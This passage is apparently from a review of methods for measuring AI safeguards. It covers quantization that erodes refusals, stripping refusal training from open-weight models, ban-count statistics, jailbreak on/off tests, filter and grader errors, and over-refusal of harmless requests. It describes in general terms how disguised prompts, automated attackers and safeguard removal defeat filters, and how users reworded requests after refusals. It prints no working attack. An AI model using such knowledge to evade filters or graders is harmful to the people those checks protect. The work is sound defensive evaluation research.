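*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines quantization, which stores a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Developers may check that a compressed model still writes well and assume that it also still refuses harmful requests. The study tested this assumption on six small open models from four families and their compressed versions, 51 versions in all. Each version received up to 735 prompts for quality and 468 for safety. The quality measures were two scores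 for similarity to a reference text and one for coherence. The safety measures covered refusal of harmful requests, resistance to attack prompts, truthfulness and bias.

Kadadekar calculated the correlation between quality and safety across the versions of each model. For all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive for at least one model and negative for at least one other. BERTScore, a similarity score, correlated positively with refusals in three models and negatively in the other three. A single correlation over all 51 versions would hide these differences.

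This result is weaker than it sounds. If quality and safety were unrelated and each model's sign were equally likely to be positive or negative, all six signs would agree in only 2 of 64 cases, so about 35 of the 36 pairings would split by chance. Each correlation also rests on only eight or nine versions. Kadadekar therefore treats the signs as a rough screen, not as significant findings. The split discredits a general rule that good quality means good safety, but it doesn't establish that the relationship really reverses from one model to another.

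Individual versions provide stronger evidence. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points while quality fell by no more than 2 points or rose.

| Model and compression method | Change in quality (BERTScore) | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.49 points | −68.18 points |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.21 points | −55.45 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.83 points | −22.73 points |
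| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.26 points | −12.27 points |

Seven of the nine came from two compression methods, AWQ and GPTQ, which produced only 11 of the versions. Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost both quality and refusals with the same two methods. Someone who tested only that model would have concluded that a drop in quality is a good warning sign of a drop in safety.

Kadadekar applied the compression and compared each version with the same model at full precision, or at the highest precision available, so confounding by indication cannot explain these losses. However, the largest models have about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and the prompts were single questions in English. Language models did the grading, although a second grader, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 answers, and its grades did not change the category of any of the nine versions.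 The study did not measure completed harm. Compression can damage a safeguard, and the study shows that a developer who watches only quality can miss the damage.

### The same open models without their safeguards

When every capable model has safeguards, researchers can sometimes create one without them for comparison by modifying an open-weight model. Anyone can modify these models because their developers have published the weights. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the refusal training from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and tested each model before and after.

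They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. They measured compliance with 1,111 openly harmful requests, using a language model to judge whether the tested model complied. They multiplied the two rates to estimate what they call effective dangerous capabilities. The table gives the biology results with and without safeguards, and its last column is the product of the published rates.

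| Model | Knowledge (with → without) | Compliance (with → without) | Product (with → without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.02 → 0.67 | 0.01 → 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.00 → 0.98 | 0.00 → 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.99 | 0.15 → 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.75 → 0.92 | 0.50 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.43 → 0.99 | 0.32 → 0.73 |
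| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.98 | 0.18 → 0.82 |

Within each family, ranking the unguarded models by knowledge gives the same order as ranking them by the product. But knowledge barely changes when the safeguards are removed. For Llama 3.1 8B it changes by 0.01, while compliance rises from none of the requests to almost all of them. A knowledge test can therefore be useless for judging refusal training even when it ranks models well. This is partly by design, because Dombrowski and colleagues record the answer option the model gives the highest probability, even when its most likely response is a refusal. That also makes the score a good way to sort models into capability tiers.

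In the Qwen rows, the stronger models also have stronger safeguards. Among the three models as released, the product falls from 0.50 to 0.18 as knowledge increases, but without safeguards it rises from 0.60 to 0.82. The larger models refuse more, so someone who studied only the released models might wrongly conclude that knowledge makes a model safer. Dombrowski and colleagues similarly conclude that tests with safeguards in place are misleading about the harm a malicious person could do with an open model, because that person can remove the safeguards.

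They report that the gap between the two conditions widens with model size. The table broadly supports this, but among the three Llama models the gap rises from 0.36 to 0.73 and then falls to 0.66 for the largest. That model has the highest product without safeguards, but it also complies more often when safeguards are in place, which narrows the gap. A wide gap can thus mean a dangerous underlying model, effective refusal training or both.

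Dombrowski and colleagues warn that the product is only a proxy, because it multiplies compliance with dangerous requests by knowledge measured on harmless questions. If a model is worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones, the product overstates the danger. Even with perfect measurements, the product is accurate only if compliance and correctness are unrelated. For example, if a model complies with half of all harmful requests and knows the right answer to half, the product is 25%, but the true share of requests that get a correct answer could be anything from 0%, if the model complies only when it doesn't know the answer, to 50%, if it complies only when it does. Guessing also inflates the product, since a model that knows nothing would still get about a quarter of four-choice questions right.

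Removing a safeguard can also change other things about a model. One removal method lowered the quality of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to harmless trivia questions from 0.93 to 0.70, while another left it at 0.92. For the smallest Qwen model, one attempt at removal lowered compliance on biology from 0.74 to 0.51. Knowledge and answer quality also fell, so the attempt had probably damaged the model as a whole. A naive comparison of compliance before and after would suggest that refusal training had made the model more compliant.

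### Counts of flagged and banned accounts

A comparison within one service avoids some of these problems, because the company and much of the system stay the same. Developers can count flagged or banned accounts each month and see whether the number falls after they add a safeguard. But the number of flags, F, depends both on the number of cases of misuse, M, and on the share that the developer detects, d:

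F = M × d.

In an invented example, misuse rises from 1,000 to 1,200 cases while detection falls from 30% to 15%, so flags fall from 300 to 180. Flags have fallen by 40% even though misuse has risen by 20%. Someone who sees only the 180 flags, and knows only that detection is between 15% and 30%, can conclude that there were between 600 and 1,200 cases. Compared with the original 1,000, that could be anything from a 40% fall to a 20% rise.

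Safeguards can change how much misuse the developer detects. A user whose request is refused may disguise the next one, so flags fall because the developer detects less of the misuse. Flags may also rise without any increase in misuse, because a new filter catches misuse that previously went undetected. Bans are even harder to interpret because they are both a record of misuse and a safeguard against it.

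Developers can partly correct for this by comparing the change with the change in something the safeguard didn't affect. König and colleagues describe this method, called difference-in-differences, for studies of training data. Suppose a developer adds a filter for cyber misuse, and cyber flags fall from 300 to 180. Meanwhile, fraud flags, which the filter doesn't affect, fall by 20%. If cyber flags would also have fallen by 20% without the filter, to 240, the filter accounts for only 60 of the 120 fewer flags. The method assumes that both counts would have followed parallel trends without the filter. It also fails if the filter changes what share of cyber misuse the developer detects, which is quite likely.

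Another remedy is to estimate the share of misuse detected from the overlap between separate sources. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, an enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and open sources as ways the company finds cases. In an invented example, if the tools find 100 accounts and the partners find 80, with 20 on both lists, the tools caught a quarter of the partners' cases. This suggests that the tools' 100 accounts are about a quarter of all cases, for a total of about 400. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The calculation assumes that the two sources find cases independently. If both mainly catch careless users, the overlap is too large and the estimate of total misuse is too low.

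### What the companies' misuse reports can show

The steep rise in Anthropic's total bans since early 2025 has all of these problems. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses a smaller and more detailed dataset of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, the help the model could give, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from about 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

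Guru and colleagues say that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts went from 0.50 (33.5 to 66.5) to 1.28 (56.1 to 43.9), an increase by a factor of about 2.5. If the mix of users had not changed, the detection rate for higher-risk accounts would have had to rise by the same factor relative to the rate for low-risk ones. That is a large change, but the company was updating its detection systems, and nobody has published the detection rates needed to determine whether it happened.

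The 832 accounts are only those with enough detail for the analysis, and users who leave a detailed record may differ from the rest. The scoring could also produce some of the rise. One component covers the model's capacity to help with the requested harm, so the same request might score higher after Anthropic released a better model. That component also gives more points for coding agents and direct programming access than for ordinary chat.

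Guru and colleagues support their reading with changes in the kinds of activity they found. Between the two halves of the year, searching for accounts inside a compromised network became 8.9% more frequent and phishing 8.6% less frequent, which suggests that users were asking for help at later stages of an attack. These figures are useful evidence about the banned accounts, but the sample would have changed in the same direction if detection had improved most for activity inside networks. Anthropic's shorter summary repeats the rise from 33% to 56% but omits the caveat about detection.

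Counting accounts is also a poor way to measure misuse. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes one person in Bangladesh who used 29 accounts to produce fake political news, and a single account that served about 70 fabricated news websites. The first case adds 29 to a count of bans and the second adds one. In another case, a French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely with access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared under those customers' names.

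The report goes further than a ban count by following some operations after their content left the service. The roughly 70 websites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most drew little observable interest from real readers, so a measure of output would have exaggerated their influence. Russian propaganda for the Central African Republic reached a larger audience because a radio station broadcast it daily. Such cases can show that a kind of misuse occurs, and sometimes how widely it spread, but not how common it is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and states that they are not typical.

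OpenAI's reports have a similar form. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, consists of case studies on subjects such as romance scams and covert influence operations. The number of cases in a report depends on what investigators found and chose to publish, so a report with fewer cases is not evidence of less misuse.

### Evidence on displacement

Displacement could change the conclusion about whether a safeguard reduces misuse, as the earlier example with 1,000 users showed. To observe displacement directly, researchers would have to follow people from a refusal or ban on one service to their next attempt elsewhere, and compare them with similar people who were not blocked. The published evidence falls well short of this.

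Some malicious users already work across several systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes people who appear to have used, or tried to use, models from both OpenAI and another American laboratory. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an influence operation, probably from Russia, had returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. The earlier disruption therefore did not end the operation. The operation's apparent use of video models is weaker evidence of displacement, since people also combine tools that do different jobs.

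There is better evidence that people persist on the same service. Anthropic found three accounts linked to Iranian state propaganda bodies, although it blocks access from Iran. In the Malaysian and Central African influence operations, Claude refused some requests, and the users carried on with reworded requests or a different version of the content. These are direct observations of what people did after a refusal, but they cover only users Anthropic caught, so we can't tell from them how many others gave up.

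Developers usually can't follow a blocked user who leaves, so flagged requests could fall because a safeguard prevented harm or because it shifted the harm to another service. Companies could learn more by matching banned users across services, and Anthropic already shares technical traces of some operations with other companies. A match would still not prove that the ban caused the user to move.

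Open-weight models are the most obvious destination for blocked users, because a company can't ban anyone from a model that runs on the user's own computer. Dombrowski and colleagues show that such models can answer nearly all harmful requests once someone removes their refusal training. Displacement is therefore possible, but none of the cases above documents a blocked user moving to an open-weight model. Some evidence suggests that open models are not a full substitute. Anthropic describes a trade in stolen access to its models and a criminal group that repeatedly tried and failed to reach an unreleased one. But stolen access also appeals to criminals because it lets them work at someone else's expense and under someone else's name.

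Displacement also undermines the comparison between models described at the start of this section. Such comparisons assume that a safeguard on one model leaves misuse of the others unchanged. Statisticians call this assumption no interference, and König and colleagues note that it has received little attention in research on single training runs. Suppose that two services each have 100 successful harmful tasks a year. A safeguard on the first prevents 40 there, but 20 of them happen on the second instead. The first service now has 60 and the second has 120, so a researcher who compares them would credit the safeguard with preventing 60 tasks. The safeguard actually prevented 20, since the total fell from 200 to 180.

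## Controlled tests with the safeguard on and off

A developer can avoid many of the problems of comparing different models by sending the same prompts to one model with the safeguard on and again with it off. The same grader judges both sets of answers, and the developer compares the attack success rates. Because only the safeguard differs, confounding by indication cannot explain the result.

### What the test identifies

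The test measures a safeguard's effect on the attack success rate for one set of requests, one model and one grader. Each request serves as its own control, and only requests whose results differ with the safeguard on and off contribute to the estimate. Alotaibi and Ahmed, for example, tested a safeguard that sends the model several slightly altered copies of a request and returns the kind of answer that most copies received. On one set of 100 prompts, 12 succeeded only with the safeguard off and 23 only with it on, so the attack success rate rose from 42% to 53%. If each of those 35 prompts had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the safeguard did harm.

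Both arms must receive the same prompts. In the same study, an automated attacker searched for prompts separately in each arm. It succeeded on 15% of the harmful tasks with the safeguard off and 50% with it on. Most of that difference came from the prompts rather than the safeguard, since the prompts found with the safeguard on also succeeded 42% of the time against the unprotected model.

Results also vary by chance. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) repeated 18 of the tests in *0%, 45%, or 99%* on different days without changing anything else. The attack success rate differed between days by a median of 2 points and a maximum of 10. A developer can estimate this variation by running the unprotected arm twice.

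For a filter that either blocks a request or passes it on unchanged, the effect has a simple form:

fall in attack success rate = P(Y₀ = 1) × P(blocked | Y₀ = 1).

Here Y₀ is 1 if the request would succeed without the filter and 0 if it would fail. The first factor is the attack success rate without the filter, and the second is the share of requests that would otherwise succeed but are stopped by the filter. Blocking a request that would have failed anyway raises the block rate but doesn't change the attack success rate.

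Both factors depend on which requests the developer tests. One filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study blocked every prompt from one automated attack and none from another. The first attack's success rate fell from 32% to 0%. The second's was 74% without the filter and 72% with it, a difference within the margin of error. A test set with equal numbers of prompts from each attack would show a fall from 53% to 36%, which matches neither attack's result. Developers rarely know how often real attackers use each kind of request, and attackers can change the mix.

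The effect of the strongest safeguard in the study, a separate language model trained to classify requests and answers, also depended on the attacker. It cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3% against one automated attacker, but only from 22% to 19% against another. The attackers searched for prompts separately with the safeguard on and off, so the effect on a fixed set of prompts may be larger or smaller.

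Even a well-run test of this kind covers only the step from request to answer, so it leaves out displacement and repeated attempts.

### Which refusals come from the filter

When the filter is on, both the filter and the model can refuse a request. Researchers who report only total refusals may credit the filter with refusals that the model would have made anyway.

Zhang and colleagues separated the two with a simple count. When a filter blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never receives the request. The researchers counted exact copies of that message as filter blocks, and used a language model to identify refusals among the other answers. The filter's share is

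share = filter blocks / (filter blocks + model refusals).

One study put WildGuard, a public text-only filter, in front of two open models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each condition had 100 harmful requests. The filter and the models stayed the same, but the share ranged from 0% to 99%.

| What the filter read | Blocked by the filter | Refused by the model | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request was in a part of the input that the filter doesn't receive | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
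| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The undisguised request | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In the first condition, the filter blocked none of the harmful requests, but it also let through all 200 harmless requests presented in the same way. Its decision therefore did not depend on the content, so the zero doesn't mean that it misjudged the requests. The total number of refusals does not show this. A service using InternVL3 and a text-only filter refused 91 of 100 harmful requests, even though the filter blocked none of them. With a filter that read the whole input, the service refused all 100, and the filter itself blocked 99 of them.

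A controlled test can greatly exaggerate how much a filter helps if the evaluator gives the filter the wrong input. An attacker disguises a request so that the filter won't recognise it. The evaluator has the original on file and mistakenly gives that to the filter, while the model receives the disguised version. A filter in a real service would never have the original. With this mistake, WildGuard appeared to cut attack success by 38 to 59 points. When it read the disguised requests, the reduction was 9 to 20 points.

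The mistake is easy to make because test files often store the original request beside the disguised one. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of four other testing programs and a widely used benchmark. They found designs that make the mistake more likely but no published results inflated by it, so their study does not show that the mistake is common.

Their largest example concerns a different safeguard, ECSO, which prompts the model to check whether its first answer was harmful. If the model classifies the answer as harmful, ECSO has it answer again from a written description of the image instead of the image. The safeguard runs only when a request includes an image, so the researchers could switch it on by attaching an unrelated one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and one kind of disguise, this reduced attack success from 68% to 5%, a benefit of 63 percentage points. But ECSO had been working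 from the undisguised request. When it worked from the text the attacker had sent, the benefit was 3 points, and in a repeat of the test it was 11. Neither benefit was statistically significant.

The researchers expected the undisguised text to help mainly by making the harm check more accurate. They tested this by giving the text to one step of ECSO at a time, using the two open models. It made no significant difference in the harm check. In the final step, where the model writes its second answer, it lowered attack success on one kind of disguise by 18 points for one model and 26 for the other. Much of the measured benefit therefore came from the evaluator in effect replacing the attack with a plain harmful request, which the models refused more readily.

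The error does not affect every safeguard. Another safeguard, which rewrites the prompt and chooses among several answers, cut InternVL3's attack success on one kind of disguise from 57% to about 2%, whichever text the evaluator supplied. Its protection came from the rewriting, which always used the disguised version. The two ways of testing ECSO also gave similar results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with falls of 24 and 27 points.

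Even an accurate refusal rate does not measure how much harm was prevented. Zhang and colleagues also report attack success with each filter on and off, which shows the difference. The table includes Llama Guard 3, another public text filter.

| Model | Filter and type of request | Blocked out of 100 | Filter's share of refusals | Attack success, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | Llama Guard 3, plain | 81 | 84% | 5% → 5% |
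| Pixtral | Llama Guard 3, plain | 81 | 89% | 45% → 9% |
| InternVL3 | WildGuard, disguised | 28 | 45% | 57% → 48% |
| Pixtral | WildGuard, disguised | 28 | 44% | 60% → 44% |

Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 requests in front of each model. This lowered attack success by 36 points with Pixtral but made no measurable difference with InternVL3, which refused nearly all of the requests on its own. WildGuard produced a much smaller share of the refusals on disguised requests, yet it lowered InternVL3's attack success by 9 points. This is possible because, under the formula above, every block adds to a filter's share of refusals, even if the request would have failed anyway and blocking it has no effect on attack success. Without a filter, InternVL3 had only five successes on plain requests, so no filter could have lowered its attack success on them by more than five points.

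### Adding harmless requests to the test

Because a safeguard that refuses everything would bring attack success to zero, a developer has to send harmless requests through both arms as well.

Zhang and colleagues ran tests with and without SAGE, a safeguard that adds an instruction to each request telling the model to check the request for harm before answering. These results are for one way of disguising harmful requests, with no image attached.

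| Model | Attack success, off → on | Harmless requests refused, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40% → 13% | 11% → 91% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53% → 5% | 4% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35% → 3% | 12% → 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% → 8% | 3% → 14% |

Attack success fell sharply for all four models with SAGE on, but the share of harmless requests they refused differed greatly. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused nine in ten. Much of its apparent gain in safety may therefore have come from refusing almost everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a larger fall in attack success and refused far fewer harmless requests.

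The share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks also depends on which ones are tested. WildGuard blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but 78 of 100 that researchers had selected because they resemble harmful ones. The rate that real users would experience depends on how often they send each kind, so neither figure measures it.

The SAGE comparison has a gap: the harmful requests were disguised and the harmless ones were not. A model might refuse disguised text because it looks suspicious, whatever it asks for. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* tests this by disguising both. The study used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same themes. It defines the harm gap as

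harm gap = refusal rate for harmful requests − refusal rate for harmless requests.

A model that refuses both equally often has a harm gap of zero.

| Model | Plain: harmful / harmless refused | Plain: harm gap | Disguised: harmful / harmless refused | Disguised: harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% / 10% | 82 points | 99% / 99% | 0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% / 11% | 81 points | 91% / 30% | 61 points |
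| Tülu 3 8B | 95% / 16% | 79 points | 93% / 48% | 45 points |
| Mistral 7B | 38% / 1% | 37 points | 91% / 63% | 28 points |

In a test with only disguised harmful requests, all four models would have refusal rates between 91% and 99%, with Llama's the highest. But Llama refused disguised harmless requests just as often as disguised harmful ones, while Qwen still refused the harmful ones more often. Disguising the requests raised Mistral's refusal rate on harmful ones from 38% to 91%, which looks like a large safety gain, but its refusal rate on harmless ones rose even more.

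The disguised text came with instructions for reading it. To test whether those instructions caused the refusals, the researchers put them around plain text. Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%, while Qwen's rose only from 11% to 12%. Most of Llama's extra refusals on disguised text therefore came from the instructions rather than the disguise.

The study compares models and formats rather than a filter switched on and off, and its closest match to the on/off design is a comparison of training stages. Tülu 3's developers published a version of the model after each of three training stages, all from the same base model. From the first version to the last, refusals of disguised harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, a change of five requests that was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Refusals of disguised harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the harm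 gap between the two rates grew from 20 to 46 points (95% confidence interval for the change, 14 to 38). Measuring only harmful requests would have shown no clear change, or perhaps a slight loss of safety, and missed the model's improvement in distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

The size of the problem depends on the disguise. With a second kind of disguise, Llama kept a harm gap of 18 points and Qwen had one of 77, so the complete loss shown in the table doesn't happen with all disguised text. A larger harm gap doesn't mean less misuse, because a model that refuses everything has no harm gap but gives no harmful answers. A company may decide that refusing all unusual text of some kind is worthwhile if few ordinary users send it, but it first needs to know how many harmless requests it would refuse.

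### Fewer successful attacks but a higher success rate

Some filters block a request when a score for harmful intent passes a threshold. Developers usually judge such a score by how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a score that does this well also identifies the attacks that succeed.

The researchers computed their score from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B before it wrote an answer. They measured the score's accuracy with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and tested each in its original form and rewritten as an attack prompt. Rewriting raised the number of harmful answers from 5 to 27 out of 100, but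 lowered the AUROC for harmful intent from 0.936 to 0.803.

The score did worse on the 100 rewritten harmful requests, where its AUROC for separating successful attacks from failed ones was 0.220 (95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.343). This means a successful attack scored higher than a failed one only 22% of the time. The score ranked these most important cases in roughly reverse order, although it still separated harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that rewriting a request may weaken the signs of harm that the score relies on and separately make the model more likely to comply.

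They then set a threshold at which the filter blocked 5.7% of a separate set of harmless requests. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

| | Before filtering | Blocked | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 27 | 4 | 23 |
| Failed attacks | 73 | 31 | 42 |
| Total | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| Success rate | 27.0% | 11.4% | 35.4% |

The filter reduced the number of successful attacks from 27 to 23, but it also blocked 31 attacks that would have failed. As a result, the success rate among admitted requests rose from 27/100 = 0.270 to 23/65 = 0.354. This rate rises whenever a filter blocks a smaller share of the successful requests (here 15%) than of all requests (here 35%).

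A stricter threshold makes the contrast larger. When the filter blocked 11.1% of harmless requests, it stopped 8 attacks that would have succeeded and 59 that would have failed anyway. That left 19 successes among the 33 requests it let through, or 58%. By this rate, the stricter setting looks more dangerous than the looser one, even though it prevented twice as many successful attacks.

The right measure of the safeguard's effect is the number of successes out of the original 100 requests, which fell. The rate among admitted requests is useful for other decisions, such as how closely to monitor requests that have passed the filter. That rate also depends on who uses the service. Suppose the same 100 attacks arrive with 10,000 harmless requests, none of which leads to a harmful answer, and the filter blocks 570 of the harmless requests and admits 9,430. With the same filter and attacks, the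 rate of harmful answers now falls from 27/10,100 = 0.27% before filtering to 23/9,495 = 0.24% afterwards.

Whether the filter outperforms random blocking depends on whether the two are matched on attacks blocked or on harmless requests blocked. Blocking 35% of all requests at random would stop about nine successful attacks, more than twice as many as the filter, but it would also stop 35% of harmless requests, compared with the filter's 5.7%. Blocking 5.7% of all requests at random would stop only one or two successful attacks. Luo and colleagues calculate that the filter stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking that stops the same share of harmless requests. They describe the problem as poor allocation, because the filter uses most of its blocks on attacks that would have failed.

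A better score seems possible. The researchers trained one on whether attacks succeeded. When it blocked the same number of requests as the original score, attacks succeeded in about 4 of the 65 admitted requests (6.2%), compared with 23 for the original. The new score was trained on attacks on the same model and similar prompts, so it may do less well elsewhere.

The study's main weakness is that it had only 27 successful attacks. A second grader accepted only 14 of them, although the AUROC was still 0.220. The researchers also paired scores from three models with answers from three models. Successful attacks scored reliably lower than failed ones in six of the nine pairings and reliably higher in none, but two of the three results for Mistral's answers were close to chance. The study shows that a good test of harmful intent can be a bad test of attack success, but it doesn't show that this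 is true of filters in general.

### Several safeguards at once

A developer that uses several safeguards can compare the whole set with the unprotected model, or switch on one safeguard at a time. The second approach requires less testing because the developer can reuse the results for different combinations. Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of seven safeguards shows the problem with inferring the effect of the whole set from these individual results.

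The main automated attack succeeded 74% of the time on the first model, and five of the seven safeguards had no clear effect on that rate. The safeguard that uses altered copies lowered it to 65%, and the separate classifying model lowered it to 3%.

A high block rate did not always mean that a safeguard worked. On the second model, one safeguard blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts (64%), but the results with and without it were almost the same (correlation 0.965) because nearly all of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. Another safeguard blocked only 295 prompts but changed the results much more (correlation 0.520). A developer who had not also tested the model with the safeguards off would probably have kept the less effective safeguard.

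The unprotected arm is also necessary for understanding correlated failures, represented by ρ in the opening section's formula for two filters. On the first model, two of the safeguards blocked none of the 800 shared prompts, so both reproduced the unprotected model's results and their failures had a correlation of exactly 1. Without the unprotected arm for comparison, that correlation might suggest that the two safeguards had the same blind spot.

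Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked each safeguard separately and compared which of 100 harmful tasks succeeded. Correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the strong classifier, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But repeated runs against the unprotected model had an average correlation of 0.62. Some tasks were easier than others with or without a safeguard. When the researchers adjusted for each task's success rate on the unprotected model, the average correlation between safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171. The safeguards failed on many of the same tasks mostly because of the tasks and the model, and there was no clear evidence that similar safeguards shared particular weaknesses. On the second model, attacks succeeded too rarely for a reliable comparison.

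The difficulty of the tasks also makes it wrong to multiply the safeguards' separate results to estimate their combined effect. The six weaker safeguards let through between 65% and 75% of attacks when tested alone. Multiplying the six rates gives about 14%, but the combined set let through 57%. Each separate rate already reflects the 26% of attacks that failed against the unprotected model, so multiplying the rates counts those failures six times.

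Alotaibi and Ahmed used a better estimate, the share of tasks on which the attacker had beaten all six safeguards separately. This gave 47%, still 10 points too low (p = 0.0018). The strongest safeguard alone let the attacker through on 65% of tasks. Using all six together improved on that by about 7 points, rather than the estimated 17.

The researchers attribute the error to interactions between safeguards, but chance could explain part of it. A task counts towards the 47% only if an attacker succeeds in six separate searches, so one unlucky search makes the set of safeguards look stronger. For example, the estimate for two text filters that blocked none of the main attack's prompts was 65%, but the assembled pair let through 72%, the same as the stronger filter alone. The predicted benefit probably came from random differences between searches.

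Interactions between safeguards are easier to see in refusals of harmless requests, because no attacker is searching for a way past the safeguards. Together, the seven safeguards refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that none of them refused alone. The unprotected model refused 8%. On a second set of harmless requests, chosen to be easily mistaken for harmful ones, the combined safeguards refused 398 of 400, and the unprotected model refused 16%. Some of the safeguards change the instructions or the text that reaches the model, so together they can cause refusals that none would cause alone.

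Finally, missing grades can distort the difference between arms. The language model used as the grader declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers. If the researchers had counted these as failed attacks, the attack success rate would have been 7 to 9 points too low for the unprotected model and for six of the seven safeguards. A second grader judged 167 of the 240 to be successful attacks. Under the main attack, the strong classifier had no missing grades because it blocked nearly everything before there was an answer to judge. The error would therefore have lowered the unprotected model's rate from 74% to 66% but left the classifier's at 3%, reducing the classifier's measured benefit from 71 points to 63.

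## Errors that come from how answers are graded

Missing grades in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study distorted the comparison between a protected and an unprotected model. A grader that judges every answer can also distort the comparison by judging some answers incorrectly. The size of the distortion depends mainly on whether the grader is equally accurate with the safeguard on and off.

### How mistakes change the measured effect

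A grader's sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly harmful answers that it marks as harmful. Its specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmless. If a share p of the answers is truly harmful, the grader reports

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

The first term is the harmful answers it catches, and the second is its false alarms. Let the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the safeguard on and off. If the grader is equally accurate in both arms, subtracting one report from the other gives

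q₁ − q₀ = (Se + Sp − 1) × (p₁ − p₀).

The grader therefore multiplies the true effect by a constant, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The constant is positive for any grader better than guessing, so the measured effect has the same sign as the true one. In a hypothetical example, a safeguard cuts attack success from 40% to 10%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, which makes the constant 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. The measured rate falls from 39% to 13.5%, a drop of 25.5 points instead of 30. A developer who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can divide the measured drop by 0.85 to recover the true effect.

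If sensitivity is higher by a and specificity higher by b with the safeguard on, the result is

q₁ − q₀ = (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1) × (p₁ − p₀) + a × p₁ − b × (1 − p₁).

The last two terms are a bias that exists even when the safeguard does nothing. Schultzberg works through a case about a customer support agent, in which a positive verdict means a good answer. A change to the agent raises the true share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 for the old version, but it recognises only 87% of the new version's good answers. It reports

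- old version: 0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37 = 58.55%;
- new version: 0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 58.30%.

A true gain of 2.0 points is reported as a loss of 0.25. The grader shrinks the gain to 1.70 points (0.85 × 2.0), and its lower sensitivity then subtracts 1.95 (0.03 × 65). The same arithmetic applies to a safeguard that backfires. If the safeguard raised the share of harmful answers from 63% to 65%, and the grader missed three more of every hundred harmful answers, the developer would record a slight improvement.

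A larger test does not help, because it reduces random variation but not the bias. Schultzberg calculates that when the true gain is 1.6 points from a starting share of 60%, a test with 1,000 tasks per arm gives the wrong sign 58% of the time. With 100,000 tasks per arm, this rises to about 99%, because the results cluster more tightly around the wrong answer.

The bias can't exceed the larger of the differences in sensitivity and specificity. If a developer knows only that neither differs by more than three points, a reported loss of 0.25 is compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2 points, so it is almost no evidence of whether the true effect is a loss or a gain. A three-point difference could reverse the two-point fall that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured for one filter under one attack, but not the 71-point fall they measured for their strongest safeguard. In practice, the size of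 the problem depends on how much the accuracy of real graders varies.

### Refusal phrases that mislead guard models

Safeguards often change the style of answers. Refusal training or an added instruction may lead a model to apologise, attach warnings or begin with a refusal and then answer anyway. If this wording affects the grader's scores, the grader's accuracy will be different with the safeguard than without it, even if the harmful content is the same. A filter that only blocks or admits requests changes which answers are left to grade, and the grader may miss harmful content more often in those answers.

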